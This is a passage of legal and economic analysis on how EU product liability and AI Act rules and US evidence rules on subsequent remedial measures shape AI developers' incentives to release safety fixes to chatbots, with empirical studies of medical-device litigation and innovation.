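*P*, the amount a fix adds to liability for past injuries, depends partly on what a court may infer from the fix. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective "for the sole reason" that its maker later released an update. Someone injured by the old version therefore cannot win with the release notes alone.

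Because of the word "sole," a court can still consider the update alongside other evidence. Article 7(2)(g) goes further and requires a court to consider recalls and other safety interventions, whether a public authority or the company itself made them. A developer that announces a patch for a dangerous fault has arguably made such an intervention. Recital 34 adds that an intervention should not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. A court can therefore treat the fix as evidence of a defect but should not presume a defect from the fix alone. This should make *P* smaller than in Ben-Shahar's model, where every past user wins after a recall, but still greater than zero. By contrast, American federal courts keep evidence of some later fixes from the jury under Rule 407.

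A company that fixes a model without announcing it may still have to disclose the fix in court. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but if the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The tests behind a safety update are an obvious thing to request, but a claimant can just as easily request the tests behind a fault that the company measured and never fixed, and those records look worse. The risk of disclosure is therefore a poor reason to withhold a fix once the investigation is complete.

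### When an update makes a new product

Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Under Article 4(18), a court first looks for a test in the safety rules that cover the product. If those rules have no threshold, the change is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
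- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A safety update that only reduces an existing risk does not meet the second condition. Under the recital, however, any change to a product's "risk profile" is substantial, and that would include a filter that halves the risk. A court should follow the article because it is the binding text, but a cautious company lawyer might focus on the recital first.

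For a product subject to the 2024 directive from the start, a substantial modification carries only slightly more direct legal risk than a smaller update. Under Article 17, injured people lose their right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, while smaller updates leave the old one running. This could matter to a maker of lifts, but AI developers rarely keep a model in service for anything like ten years. After a substantial modification, the maker also can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the product first went on the market, but the maker of a hosted chatbot has already lost that defence for faults in its software.

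### A companion chatbot from November 2026

Under Articles 2 and 21 of the new directive, the 1985 directive continues to govern products that were on the market before the new rules apply. Suppose a company first sells a hosted companion chatbot in the EU in November 2026, a few weeks before that date. The 1985 directive is more favourable to the company because lawyers dispute whether it covers software at all, its later-defect defence has no exceptions for updates, and its development-risk defence depends only on what was knowable at release.

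In June 2027 the company could add a filter that catches more conversations about self-harm. If the filter only lowers the risk, it is not a substantial modification, and the old rules still apply to the chatbot. But the company would have to check for side effects. If the filter abruptly ends conversations with people in crisis, a claimant could argue that it creates a new hazard, and the company would then have to show that it had foreseen the change in its first risk assessment.

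The company could instead give the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations. If the first risk assessment did not consider this feature, and the chatbot starts to bring up a user's past suicide attempt at bad moments, the update meets both conditions for a substantial modification. No court has decided whether such an update also moves the chatbot from the 1985 directive to the new one.

Recital 40 supports the view that the update brings the chatbot under the new directive. When a company substantially modifies a product through a software update, the modified product should count as made available, or put into service, at the time of the modification. If the chatbot legally became a new product in June 2027, it was made available after the new rules began to apply. However, Article 2, which sets the directive's scope, does not mention modifications, whereas Article 17, on the ten-year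 period, does. The company could argue that the legislators covered modified products where they wanted to and otherwise left older products outside the directive. It could add that the scope depends on when a product was "placed on the market", which means its first supply in the EU, while recital 40 uses "made available", which covers any supply. The argument for applying the new directive seems stronger, because a new product must have its own first supply.

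Law firms have been less precise about this point. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any substantial modification or update "may" bring an older product under the new directive, and Product Law Perspective says the same without the "may". Neither cites a ruling. Including ordinary updates goes too far, because the category of substantial modification would then have little purpose. A company that took the warning literally might hold back the harmless filter as well as the risky memory feature.

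The company's remaining option is to do nothing about a fault it knows of. If the fault was there in November 2026, the later-defect defence fails even under the 1985 rules. But a fault can develop later, for example if the helpline that the chatbot recommends closes and people in danger call a dead number. The company could then argue under the 1985 rules that the defect arose after the sale, and it might owe nothing. It would not have this defence if it had launched the same chatbot in January 2027.

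| Choice in June 2027 | Chatbot first sold in November 2026 | Chatbot first sold in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that only lowers risk | Stays under the 1985 rules | 2024 rules; ten-year period continues |
| Memory feature with an unforeseen hazard | Probably moves to the 2024 rules; undecided | 2024 rules; ten-year period restarts |
| Nothing, and the fault was there at launch | No later-defect defence | No later-defect defence |
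| Nothing, and the fault arose later | Later-defect defence available | No later-defect defence if the cause is within the maker's control |

The older chatbot's maker therefore has a reason to freeze it when a later fault needs a large repair that brings new hazards. If the maker leaves the chatbot alone, it keeps the old defences and *a* stays low. If it rebuilds the chatbot, it may become strictly liable for the whole new version, including parts it did not change. Anyone else who modifies a product can escape liability for the unaffected parts under Article 11(1)(g), but the original maker cannot.

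This incentive disappears as companies retire the older products. National negligence law, which the directive leaves in place, also weakens it, because a court may well find that a company was careless if it knew about the dead helpline number and did nothing. The directive also does not settle whether a hosted chatbot goes on the market once, at launch, or again with each new subscriber. Someone who signs up in March 2027 can argue that the company first supplied the product to them after the new rules began. If courts agreed, freezing would preserve the old defences only against customers who signed up before then.

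### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights may be exempt from the directive. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, posting software in an open repository is not in itself commercial, but supplying it in exchange for money or personal data is, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Many companies publish weights free of charge to attract customers to their paid services. The directive does not specify whether this is commercial, or how its definition of open-source software, which is based on openly shared source code, applies to weights.

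If the directive does apply, liability also depends on whether the developer still has control. Its freedom to publish a better version seems to count as an ability to supply updates, even if nobody has to install that version. Under Recital 51, a maker would not be liable when installation is beyond its control, such as when an owner does not install an update the maker supplied. A developer that publishes a fix should therefore be fairly safe from claims about copies that nobody updates, but its position is weaker if it never writes the fix, because it could have offered one.

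The developer might also be able to give up control deliberately, by releasing the weights with no means of updating them and no plan to publish another version. A court would then judge the model by the standards of its release date, and the developer could use the later-defect defence again. This protection is limited, because the developer would remain liable for faults present at release, but it would gain the protection by making future repairs harder.

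Whoever builds a chatbot from free weights and sells it is liable as the manufacturer of the whole chatbot, including any faults in the weights. A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it. It can avoid liability by showing that the damage came from a part its modification did not affect, but this would be hard after retraining, which alters weights that many different answers depend on. Adding a separate filter makes it much clearer which parts were changed, so under the directive a filter is legally safer than retraining for such a business.

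### National laws

Injured people will sue under the national laws that put the directive into effect. Member states must have these laws in place by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under Article 3, the laws cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to be.

Many states were far behind in transposing the directive in the summer of 2026. In June, Jones Day found published draft laws in Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania, among others. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that Austria was still preparing a draft, Bulgaria and Estonia planned their next steps for September, and France had set up a working group. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* announces the first adoption by a member state and adds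 that Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on the development-risk defence, compensation for losses such as pain and suffering, and the disclosure of evidence.

If a state is late in transposing the directive, an injured person generally cannot enforce it against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but the older, more generous later-defect defence could survive for a while in those countries. The delay probably affects victims more than it affects decisions about updates, because a developer that serves the whole EU with one hosted model has little to gain from leaving it unpatched in Spain when it must patch it for neighbouring countries.

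### Changing a high-risk system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 safety regulation, contains a rule triggered by changes to AI systems. The Act does not entitle injured people to damages, but the rule can affect liability because, under the product liability directive, courts must presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

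The rule covers high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A companion chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

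Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unlike the test in the liability directive, this definition does not depend on whether the change makes the system more dangerous. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, includes new input filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. An unplanned safety update could therefore require a new assessment even if it only makes the system safer.

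The provider can avoid this by planning. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) explicitly provides that changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider therefore has good reason to describe its likely safety updates broadly from the start. The exemption works best for routine maintenance, such as retraining on fresh data, and worst for urgent fixes to unexpected faults. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, eases the burden somewhat by letting a provider skip repeat tests on aspects that a change leaves alone and treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

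CERRE uses a recruitment tool to show how unclear it is which changes count as substantial. An employer might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes the results for some demographic groups. The employer might also lower the score needed to make the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could count as substantial, depending on its effects and on what the first assessment covered. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines. Until providers know which changes count, cautious ones may put off useful changes that are well short of substantial.

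A change planned in advance can still cause harm. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration on the ward. The second system sets its alarms using the first one's risk scores. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. The vendor doesn't need a new assessment because the change followed the plan, but a patient harmed when the alarms failed could still bring a liability claim.

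### General-purpose models

The most widely used chatbots run on general-purpose models, whose developers have separate duties under the AI Act. These developers gain almost nothing by leaving a model unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards. A model that its developer retrains to make it safer therefore still counts as the same model. Developers must keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. Developers of the most capable models must also keep assessing and reducing serious risks, whether or not they change the model.

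A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Retraining a model to handle conversations about self-harm would take a tiny fraction of that. Even above the threshold, the company has to document only the modification.

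Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since even a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. Still, the computing-power test keeps small safety updates from becoming a burden. The guidelines are not binding, however, and do not apply to liability law. A retrained model could therefore count as the same model under the AI Act but as a new product under the liability directive.

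### Systems that were there before the rules

The AI Act's clearest incentive to leave a system unchanged is in its treatment of older high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules and reworded Article 111, which covers systems already on the market. Some older systems and models must comply by a fixed date, while others are exempt until someone changes them.

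| What was on the market | Before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | After a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | After a significant change in design |
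| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for their type | After a significant change in design, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Vendors have a reason to hold back an update if making it triggers new duties, but not if those duties apply from a fixed date regardless. Here, the exemption for unchanged systems also covers units sold later. According to recital 39 of the regulation, a vendor that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design "remains unchanged".

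Suppose a vendor starts selling a recruitment tool in October 2027 and learns a year later that it marks down women who have taken maternity leave. Correcting a single scoring weight might not count as a significant change, but retraining the model might. The vendor would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. The exemption for changes planned in an earlier assessment would be hard to use, because older tools usually haven't had one. If the vendor had found the problem before 2 December 2027, it could have retrained the model without triggering these requirements, since only changes from that date count. The rule therefore encourages vendors to test and repair their tools before that date and to avoid changing them afterwards.

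Product liability does not offset this incentive for the recruitment tool, because discrimination by itself is not damage under the 2024 directive. Pressure to fix the tool would have to come from discrimination law, or from employers who refuse to buy it. If a diagnostic system misses tumours, strict liability to injured patients would push the vendor to repair it, but the AI Act would make the repair more expensive.

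## Whether a later fix is used against the maker in American courts

Someone injured by a chatbot will want the jury to hear that the developer later fixed it, because the fix suggests that a safer chatbot was already possible. American lawyers call a fix made after an injury a "subsequent remedial measure" if it would have made the injury less likely. Whether the jury hears about a fix depends mostly on where the trial takes place and whether the fix came before or after the injury.

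### What Rule 407 excludes

In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a later fix to prove negligence or other blameworthy conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a fix is weak evidence of fault, because careful people also learn from accidents. It cited an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that people must have been foolish in the past merely because the world "gets wiser as it gets older". The committee gave more weight to a second reason, that people should be able to make things safer without fearing that the fix will be used against them in court.

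Even a trial court can misuse evidence of a later repair. Insurance Journal's *Landlord Harmed by Before/After Repair Photos Wins New Trial Over Negligence Claim* (2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a landlord complained that the trial court had treated the repair of a staircase as proof that it was defective. The appeals court agreed that the state's version of the rule forbids this.

The rule has large exceptions. A plaintiff can use the fix to contradict a witness, which lawyers call impeachment. The plaintiff can also use it to prove that the maker controlled whatever caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, if the maker disputes those points. In one case cited by the committee, a road contractor put out warning signs after an accident, and the plaintiff could use the signs to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. If a developer denies controlling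 a business customer's chatbot and then patches it, a plaintiff could make the same argument.

The feasibility exception is harder to predict. A maker can usually avoid it by admitting that the precaution was possible, but Eberwine (2005), in *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*, found that some courts take "feasible" to mean possible and others practical. In many places, a maker disputes feasibility merely by arguing that the precaution was uneconomical. In *Kenny*, a 1978 case, a man attacked a woman on a dark railway platform, and the transit authority installed new lighting four days later. The jury could hear about the lighting because the authority had claimed to be taking all reasonable care, a claim that most defendants in negligence cases make.

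Rule 407 also protects the fix better than the investigation that leads to it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a company's investigation after an accident is not a remedial measure, so the jury may hear about it. A developer might therefore be able to exclude evidence of its new filter from the trial, but not the tests that showed why the chatbot needed one.

It is less clear whether a routine update that happens to make a model safer can be used against its developer. McQuillan (2022), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts two medical cases. In *Chlopek* (2007), a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cooling device and held that the maker's motive for changing it was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a trial judge in Ohio decided that the rule excluding such evidence covers only changes connected to the injury, since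 otherwise a change made ten years later could qualify. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach. It would leave many AI updates unprotected, because a developer that replaces a model every few months usually has several reasons for doing so. It would also give the developer a reason to record openly that a change was a response to a particular harm.

### A gear box in California

Until 1997, the federal rule mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct, and courts disagreed about whether it applied to strict liability, which requires proof of neither. An amendment that year extended the rule to product defects. California's rule still has the older wording, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

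The leading California case is *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), decided by the state's Supreme Court. In 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon. He and the driver lost their memory of the accident. Ault's lawyers argued that the aluminum gear box had broken from metal fatigue and sent the vehicle out of control. International Harvester, which made the Scout, replied that the gear box had broken on the way down. Three years after the accident, the company switched to gear boxes made of malleable iron, a stronger material. The jury heard about the switch and awarded Ault $700,000.

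The court upheld the award. It read the rule in the state's evidence code as covering only claims that depend on fault, and it doubted that the policy behind the rule made sense for mass producers. A landlord might put off mending a step for fear of what a jury would think, but a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles would be foolish to keep selling dangerous ones, because it would face many more lawsuits and bad publicity. The court therefore thought the rule would protect such a company from paying damages without making it any more likely to improve its product.

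Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that carmakers change hundreds of details every year, mostly for reasons of cost, efficiency or sales, and that a jury that hears about only one change may take it as an admission of fault. The first jury in Ault's case had failed to agree, and at the second trial his lawyers constantly stressed the new gear box. Clark also doubted that the rule does much to encourage repairs, because its exceptions mean that a company deciding whether to make a change cannot know whether a jury will hear about it. He still wanted the court to apply the rule, but this objection weakens the argument that it works as an incentive.

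International Harvester changed the gear box, which fits the majority's theory, but it did so seven years before the ruling. Its choice is therefore not evidence of how companies act once they know that a jury can hear about a change.

### The reply from Chicago

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the California reasoning in *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd.* (1984). Forrest Flaminio lost the use of his legs when his new Honda motorcycle began to wobble and left the road. He wanted the jury to see two blueprints that, according to his lawyers, showed Honda had later made the front struts two millimeters thicker to reduce the wobble. The trial judge excluded the blueprints, and the appeals court agreed.

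Judge Posner, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a big manufacturer has more future accidents to prevent than a small one. But he pointed out that it also has more past victims, each of whom could use the fix in court. "The effects of scale are symmetrical," he wrote. He added that because accidents are rare, a lawsuit from the person already injured may be much more likely than a second accident.

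A simple calculation supports Posner's point about scale, but not his conclusion. Suppose that evidence of a fix raises each past victim's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, that future victims would win half their cases, and that all awards are equal. A fix that costs nothing to make then saves the company money if it prevents more than two future injuries for every five past victims who sue. As in Ben-Shahar's recall model, the result depends on how many injuries lie ahead compared with how many have already happened, not on how many units the company has sold. A fix to the Scout probably met this condition, because an expert had reported pitted gears or cracks in 60% of the 20 or 25 vehicles inspected.

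Posner also kept the exceptions narrow. Honda did not deny that it could reduce the wobble, but argued that doing so would make the motorcycle weave more at high speed, which it considered a greater danger. The court held that Honda was disputing whether the change was worth making, not whether it was feasible. An AI developer could similarly argue that it tolerated some bad answers about self-harm to avoid refusing too many novelists. A court that follows *Kenny* might admit evidence of the fix in response to that argument.

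### Choosing the court

Federal courts often hear state-law claims when the parties are from different states. Posner held that Rule 407 applies in these cases even if the state would admit evidence of a later fix. He reasoned that the rule partly reflects Congress's distrust of juries, and that Congress may regulate federal trials. The federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighboring states had taken the opposite view, and some courts there still followed it after 1997.

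State courts follow their own rules. Most states have something close to Rule 407, and many have extended it to product defects. Committee comments published by the Minnesota Legislature cite a rejection of *Ault* and explain that the state adopted the 1997 federal wording. North Dakota made the same change in 2000. California, Colorado and several other states still admit evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases. Wisconsin did too until its legislature reversed that position in 2011.

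These differences let plaintiffs seek a more favorable rule by choosing where to sue. An American company sued in the state courts of its home state generally cannot move the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives elsewhere. A Minnesotan who sues a San Francisco developer in state court there can therefore usually rely on *Ault*, at least if the court treats the chatbot as a product. If the court treats it as a service, the plaintiff may have only a negligence claim, and California's rule then bars the plaintiff from using the fix to prove fault.

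### What jurors do with the fix

Posner's argument depends on jurors giving too much weight to a fix. If they ignored it, admitting it as evidence would deter nobody from making one. In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao and Santos (2019) tested how jurors react, using more than 1,700 people recruited online. Each watched a video of about 15 to 17 minutes in which a judge introduced a case, a lawyer for each side argued it, and the judge explained the law. They then gave a verdict. Those who found for the plaintiff also set the damages and decided whether the plaintiff was partly to blame.

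In the first experiment, a tenant sued her landlord for negligence after falling down a steep staircase. Some viewers saw a basic version of the case, and others saw one in which the landlord argued that a safer staircase was not feasible. A third version included evidence that he had later added a landing. In two more versions, the judge told the jurors that they could use this evidence for one purpose but not another, and in one of these the judge also explained that the rule exists to encourage repairs. The second experiment had a similar design. An injured snowboarder sued a manufacturer, which argued that its board was as safe as it could be while still letting customers choose their own bindings. The manufacturer later produced a safer board.

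Plaintiffs won more often in both experiments when viewers heard about the fix. The effect was smaller for the snowboard than for the staircase, but still sizable and statistically significant. The judge's instructions helped only a little. In the staircase case, the instruction with an explanation reduced the effect but did not remove it, and the simple instruction made no statistically significant difference. In the snowboard case, the simple instruction seemed to do nothing, and the apparent benefit of the instruction with an explanation could have been due to chance.

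The damages in the snowboard case were more surprising. Chao, in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, gives the figures:

| Snowboard case | Without the fix | With the fix | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages before any reduction | $310,000 | $259,000 | .076 |
| Findings that the snowboarder was partly at fault | 31% | 46% | .11 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the fix had no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below .05. Neither change meets that standard alone. Net damages, what the snowboarder would receive after a reduction for his own fault, did fall significantly (*p* = .04). A drop from $310,000 to $259,000 would offset a rise in the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. When Chao and Santos combined the chance of winning with the size of the award, they found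 no significant difference between any versions of the snowboard case.

They suspect that the redesign made the manufacturer look like a good citizen. The lower damages could also reflect a change in who set them. Only viewers who found the manufacturer liable set damages, and evidence of the fix brought more viewers into that group. If these additional viewers were less sure of their verdict, they may have awarded less and blamed the snowboarder more, which would lower the average even if the fix changed nobody else's opinion of the company. The staircase case showed no such fall in damages, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Holland & Hart's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, written for trial lawyers, suggests that a defendant might want the jury to hear about a fix only when the defendant is likely to lose on liability anyway.

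The increase in plaintiffs' wins is much better supported because it appeared in both experiments. Real jurors hear days of evidence and must agree on a verdict, which may strengthen or weaken the effect. Even so, the experiments give little support to the assumption in Ben-Shahar's recall model that every past user wins once a company acts.

### Whether companies know or care

None of this shows that a company would leave a product unfixed. For the rule to change what a company does, someone involved in the decision must know about it, expect a lawsuit in a court where it matters, and judge that the risk outweighs the benefits of the fix. Chao and Santos studied jurors, who are involved only if a case goes to trial, and most lawsuits settle before then.

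Judges have guessed at whether defendants know the rule exists. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted it in 1983, but Posner answered that large manufacturers such as Honda, which face hundreds or thousands of lawsuits, "must know all about it". Their lawyers probably do, but those lawyers may not have much influence over engineers. Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box* observes that neither side can offer data on whether the rule affects what mass producers do.

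Comparing states with different rules is of limited use for products sold nationwide. A company that sells the same product in Minnesota and California cannot easily fix it in only one state, so its products would look the same in both whether or not it feared *Ault*. Landlords would be easier to study because each building stands in one state, but the California court thought that landlords and mass producers behave differently.

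### Duties after the sale

Rule 407 governs the use of a fix as evidence, and separate rules decide when a company must act. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability sets out the post-sale duty to warn that applied in the golf car case against Textron. A company can break this duty even if its product was not defective when sold, so the duty can cover a danger discovered only through use.

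Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires a recall or the seller has chosen to undertake one, and the seller then fails to act as a reasonable person would. The Institute deliberately avoided a general duty to recall, in an explicit attempt to keep liability from discouraging safer designs. It reasoned that manufacturers often make their products safer over time and would face enormous costs if each improvement obliged them to recall everything they had already sold.

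The rule on voluntary recalls could have the opposite effect. Under section 11, a company that starts a recall and handles it badly is liable, while one that never starts is not. The Institute justifies this on the grounds that companies usually recall products voluntarily to head off a government order, so they should carry out the recall properly. That reasoning fits cars better than chatbots, since no American agency routinely orders AI developers to recall a model. But a company that never starts a recall may still be liable for the original defect or for failing to warn.

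The law is unsettled on whether replacing a hosted model counts as a recall. If it does, a developer would have to take reasonable care to reach everyone it set out to protect. For example, if it announced that it had fixed its chatbot's answers about self-harm but forgot the version in its mobile app, a user of the app could argue that the developer had undertaken a repair and done it carelessly.

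### One patch and two injured users

Suppose in March a user called Ana harms herself after the flawed chatbot gives her details it should have withheld. The developer releases a patch in May. In July a second user, Ben, harms himself after a similar conversation on a counseling app whose operator still uses a snapshot of the old version. Both sue the developer and want to use the patch as evidence that the old version was unsafe.

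| Who sues | Federal court, or a state that follows Rule 407 | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, for negligence | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ana, under strict liability | Excluded | Allowed |
| Ben, on either claim | Not barred by the rule | Not barred by the rule |

If the developer disputes control or feasibility, Ana may still be able to use the patch as evidence on that issue. If she brings both kinds of claim in California, the judge can tell the jurors to consider the patch only for strict liability, but the experiments give little reason to think they will be able to do so.

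The rule does not help the developer against Ben because the patch came before his injury. According to the committee's note to the 1997 amendment, the rule does not protect changes made before the injury at issue, even if the company made them long after designing the product. A judge can still exclude the patch under Rule 403 if it is much more likely to mislead the jury than to inform it. That would be hard to justify here, because the patch is direct evidence that the developer had a safer version two months before Ben's injury. Ben could add that the developer knew which businesses were using the snapshot and could easily have warned them.

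But if Ben was using the patched version, his complaint is about the patch itself, perhaps because it ended a conversation abruptly when he was in crisis. The jury has to hear about the patch because it is part of the product that injured him. If the developer corrects the patch in August, Rule 407 covers that second fix in both lawsuits, at least in courts that do not require a link between the fix and the particular injury.

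A developer that fixes a flaw before anyone is hurt gets less protection than one that waits until someone is. If the chatbot's developer had found the problem in its own tests and released the patch in February, and Ana had still been using the old version in March, she could have used the patch as evidence against the developer. Richardson (1996), in *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407*, objected to the amendment for this reason and wanted the rule to cover every safety change made after a product goes on sale. Wisconsin's 2011 law does roughly that for strict liability claims, although plaintiffs there can still use a later change to show that a safer design existed at the time of sale.

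Richardson's proposal makes more sense for machines that a company can no longer reach than for hosted chatbots. If the developer moves everybody to the patched version at once, the old version can no longer hurt anyone, so the gap in the rule barely affects the developer. The gap matters when the developer leaves customers on old snapshots or has published the weights. With snapshots, letting Ben use the patch against the developer gives it a reason to move the remaining customers to the patched version.

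Some harm from chatbots also builds up gradually. Someone might talk to the chatbot every night from January to June, become steadily more depressed, and attempt suicide a month after the May patch. The developer would argue that the injury began with the early conversations, before the patch, and that the patch should therefore stay out of the trial. The user's lawyers would date the injury from the suicide attempt, after the patch.

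## Statistical studies of liability and product changes in other industries

Jurors give weight to a later fix, but this affects safety only if it leads companies to hold back fixes. The best evidence on how companies behave comes from economists who compare similar firms or products before and after their legal position changed. Much of this work is about medical devices, because American regulators keep records of new devices and of significant changes to some older ones.

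### Device makers during mass lawsuits

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Galasso and Luo sorted the firms' products into 2,089 narrow categories, such as pulmonary valves, and recorded whether each firm applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each year to sell a new device in each category. Sixteen of the firms faced mass lawsuits over at least one category, with more than 215,000 individual cases in all. The study compared a firm's applications in a category during the lawsuits with its applications in that category in other years, and with the trend in categories where nobody sued.

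In the affected categories, a firm had a 37% chance of filing an application in a year without active lawsuits. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by roughly 15 percentage points, or 40%. The drop came quickly and stayed about the same size until the litigation ended. Applications returned to normal around the second year afterwards.

The result is for new devices rather than fixes to existing ones, but it held when Galasso and Luo added applications to make significant design changes to high-risk devices that the FDA had already approved. They did not report these applications separately, so the design changes alone may have followed a different pattern.

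Galasso and Luo suspect that firms were waiting for the lawsuits to end, partly for fear that plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence. Industry insiders told them of the same worry, and some lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. The timing of the slowdown also fits this explanation. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, the slowdown should have ended before the longest lawsuits did, but it didn't. The firms' other products showed no slowdown, so a general shortage of money or attention is an unlikely cause.

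However, firms that had not been sued also filed fewer applications in the affected categories, with a decline about half as large. These firms had no pending claims that a redesign could strengthen. Some may have feared being sued next, but part of the slowdown probably had another cause, such as weaker demand or uncertainty about what courts and regulators would soon require.

The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* allows a sharper test. The Court blocked state-law claims over features that the FDA had reviewed in its strictest approval process, usually including the device's design. If firms delay redesigns because they fear design claims, the remaining lawsuits should have delayed them less. For devices that had gone through this process, the link between litigation and fewer applications disappeared after 2008. However, the later estimate is imprecise, and its margin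 of error just includes a decline as large as the earlier one.

The study's main difficulty is that lawsuits are not random. A device that injures people attracts lawyers and may also be a poor prospect for further investment. To address this, Galasso and Luo used an FDA program that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of the public database between 1999 and 2019. Lawyers search that database for cases, and the hidden reports did not make lawsuits more likely. Firms with many hidden reports therefore had similar problems but fewer lawsuits. This comparison again linked litigation to fewer new devices, but it implies that the probability of a new device fell by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so it is evidence that the effect exists but not of its size.

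Firms patented at least as much during the lawsuits as before, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, although the number of patients who used each device is unknown. Firms seem to have kept working on safer designs while releasing fewer of them, which is bad for patients who need a device in the meantime.

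### Suppliers who stopped selling

A company can also respond to liability by leaving the market. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market.

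Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on companies that needed the materials. They compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits were about those. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Approvals of new implants also fell in relative terms.

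Galasso and Luo also compared American implant makers with foreign ones, who faced the same American customers and courts but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which suggests that the decline was not fully explained by patients losing confidence in implants or by implant makers fearing lawsuits of their own. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. The recovery is consistent with suppliers' fear of liability having caused the decline, though other things could have changed in that time.

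Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those implants would have caused. DuPont's patenting on polymers did not decline. DuPont had never designed the implants, so it could not easily make them safer, and it gave up almost no revenue by leaving the market.

### Liability that encouraged safer products

Many American states cap the compensation that courts can award for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared states with and without caps between 1985 and 2005 and found that inventors applied for about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments where caps were in force. If liability mainly discouraged new technology, caps should have led to more patents.

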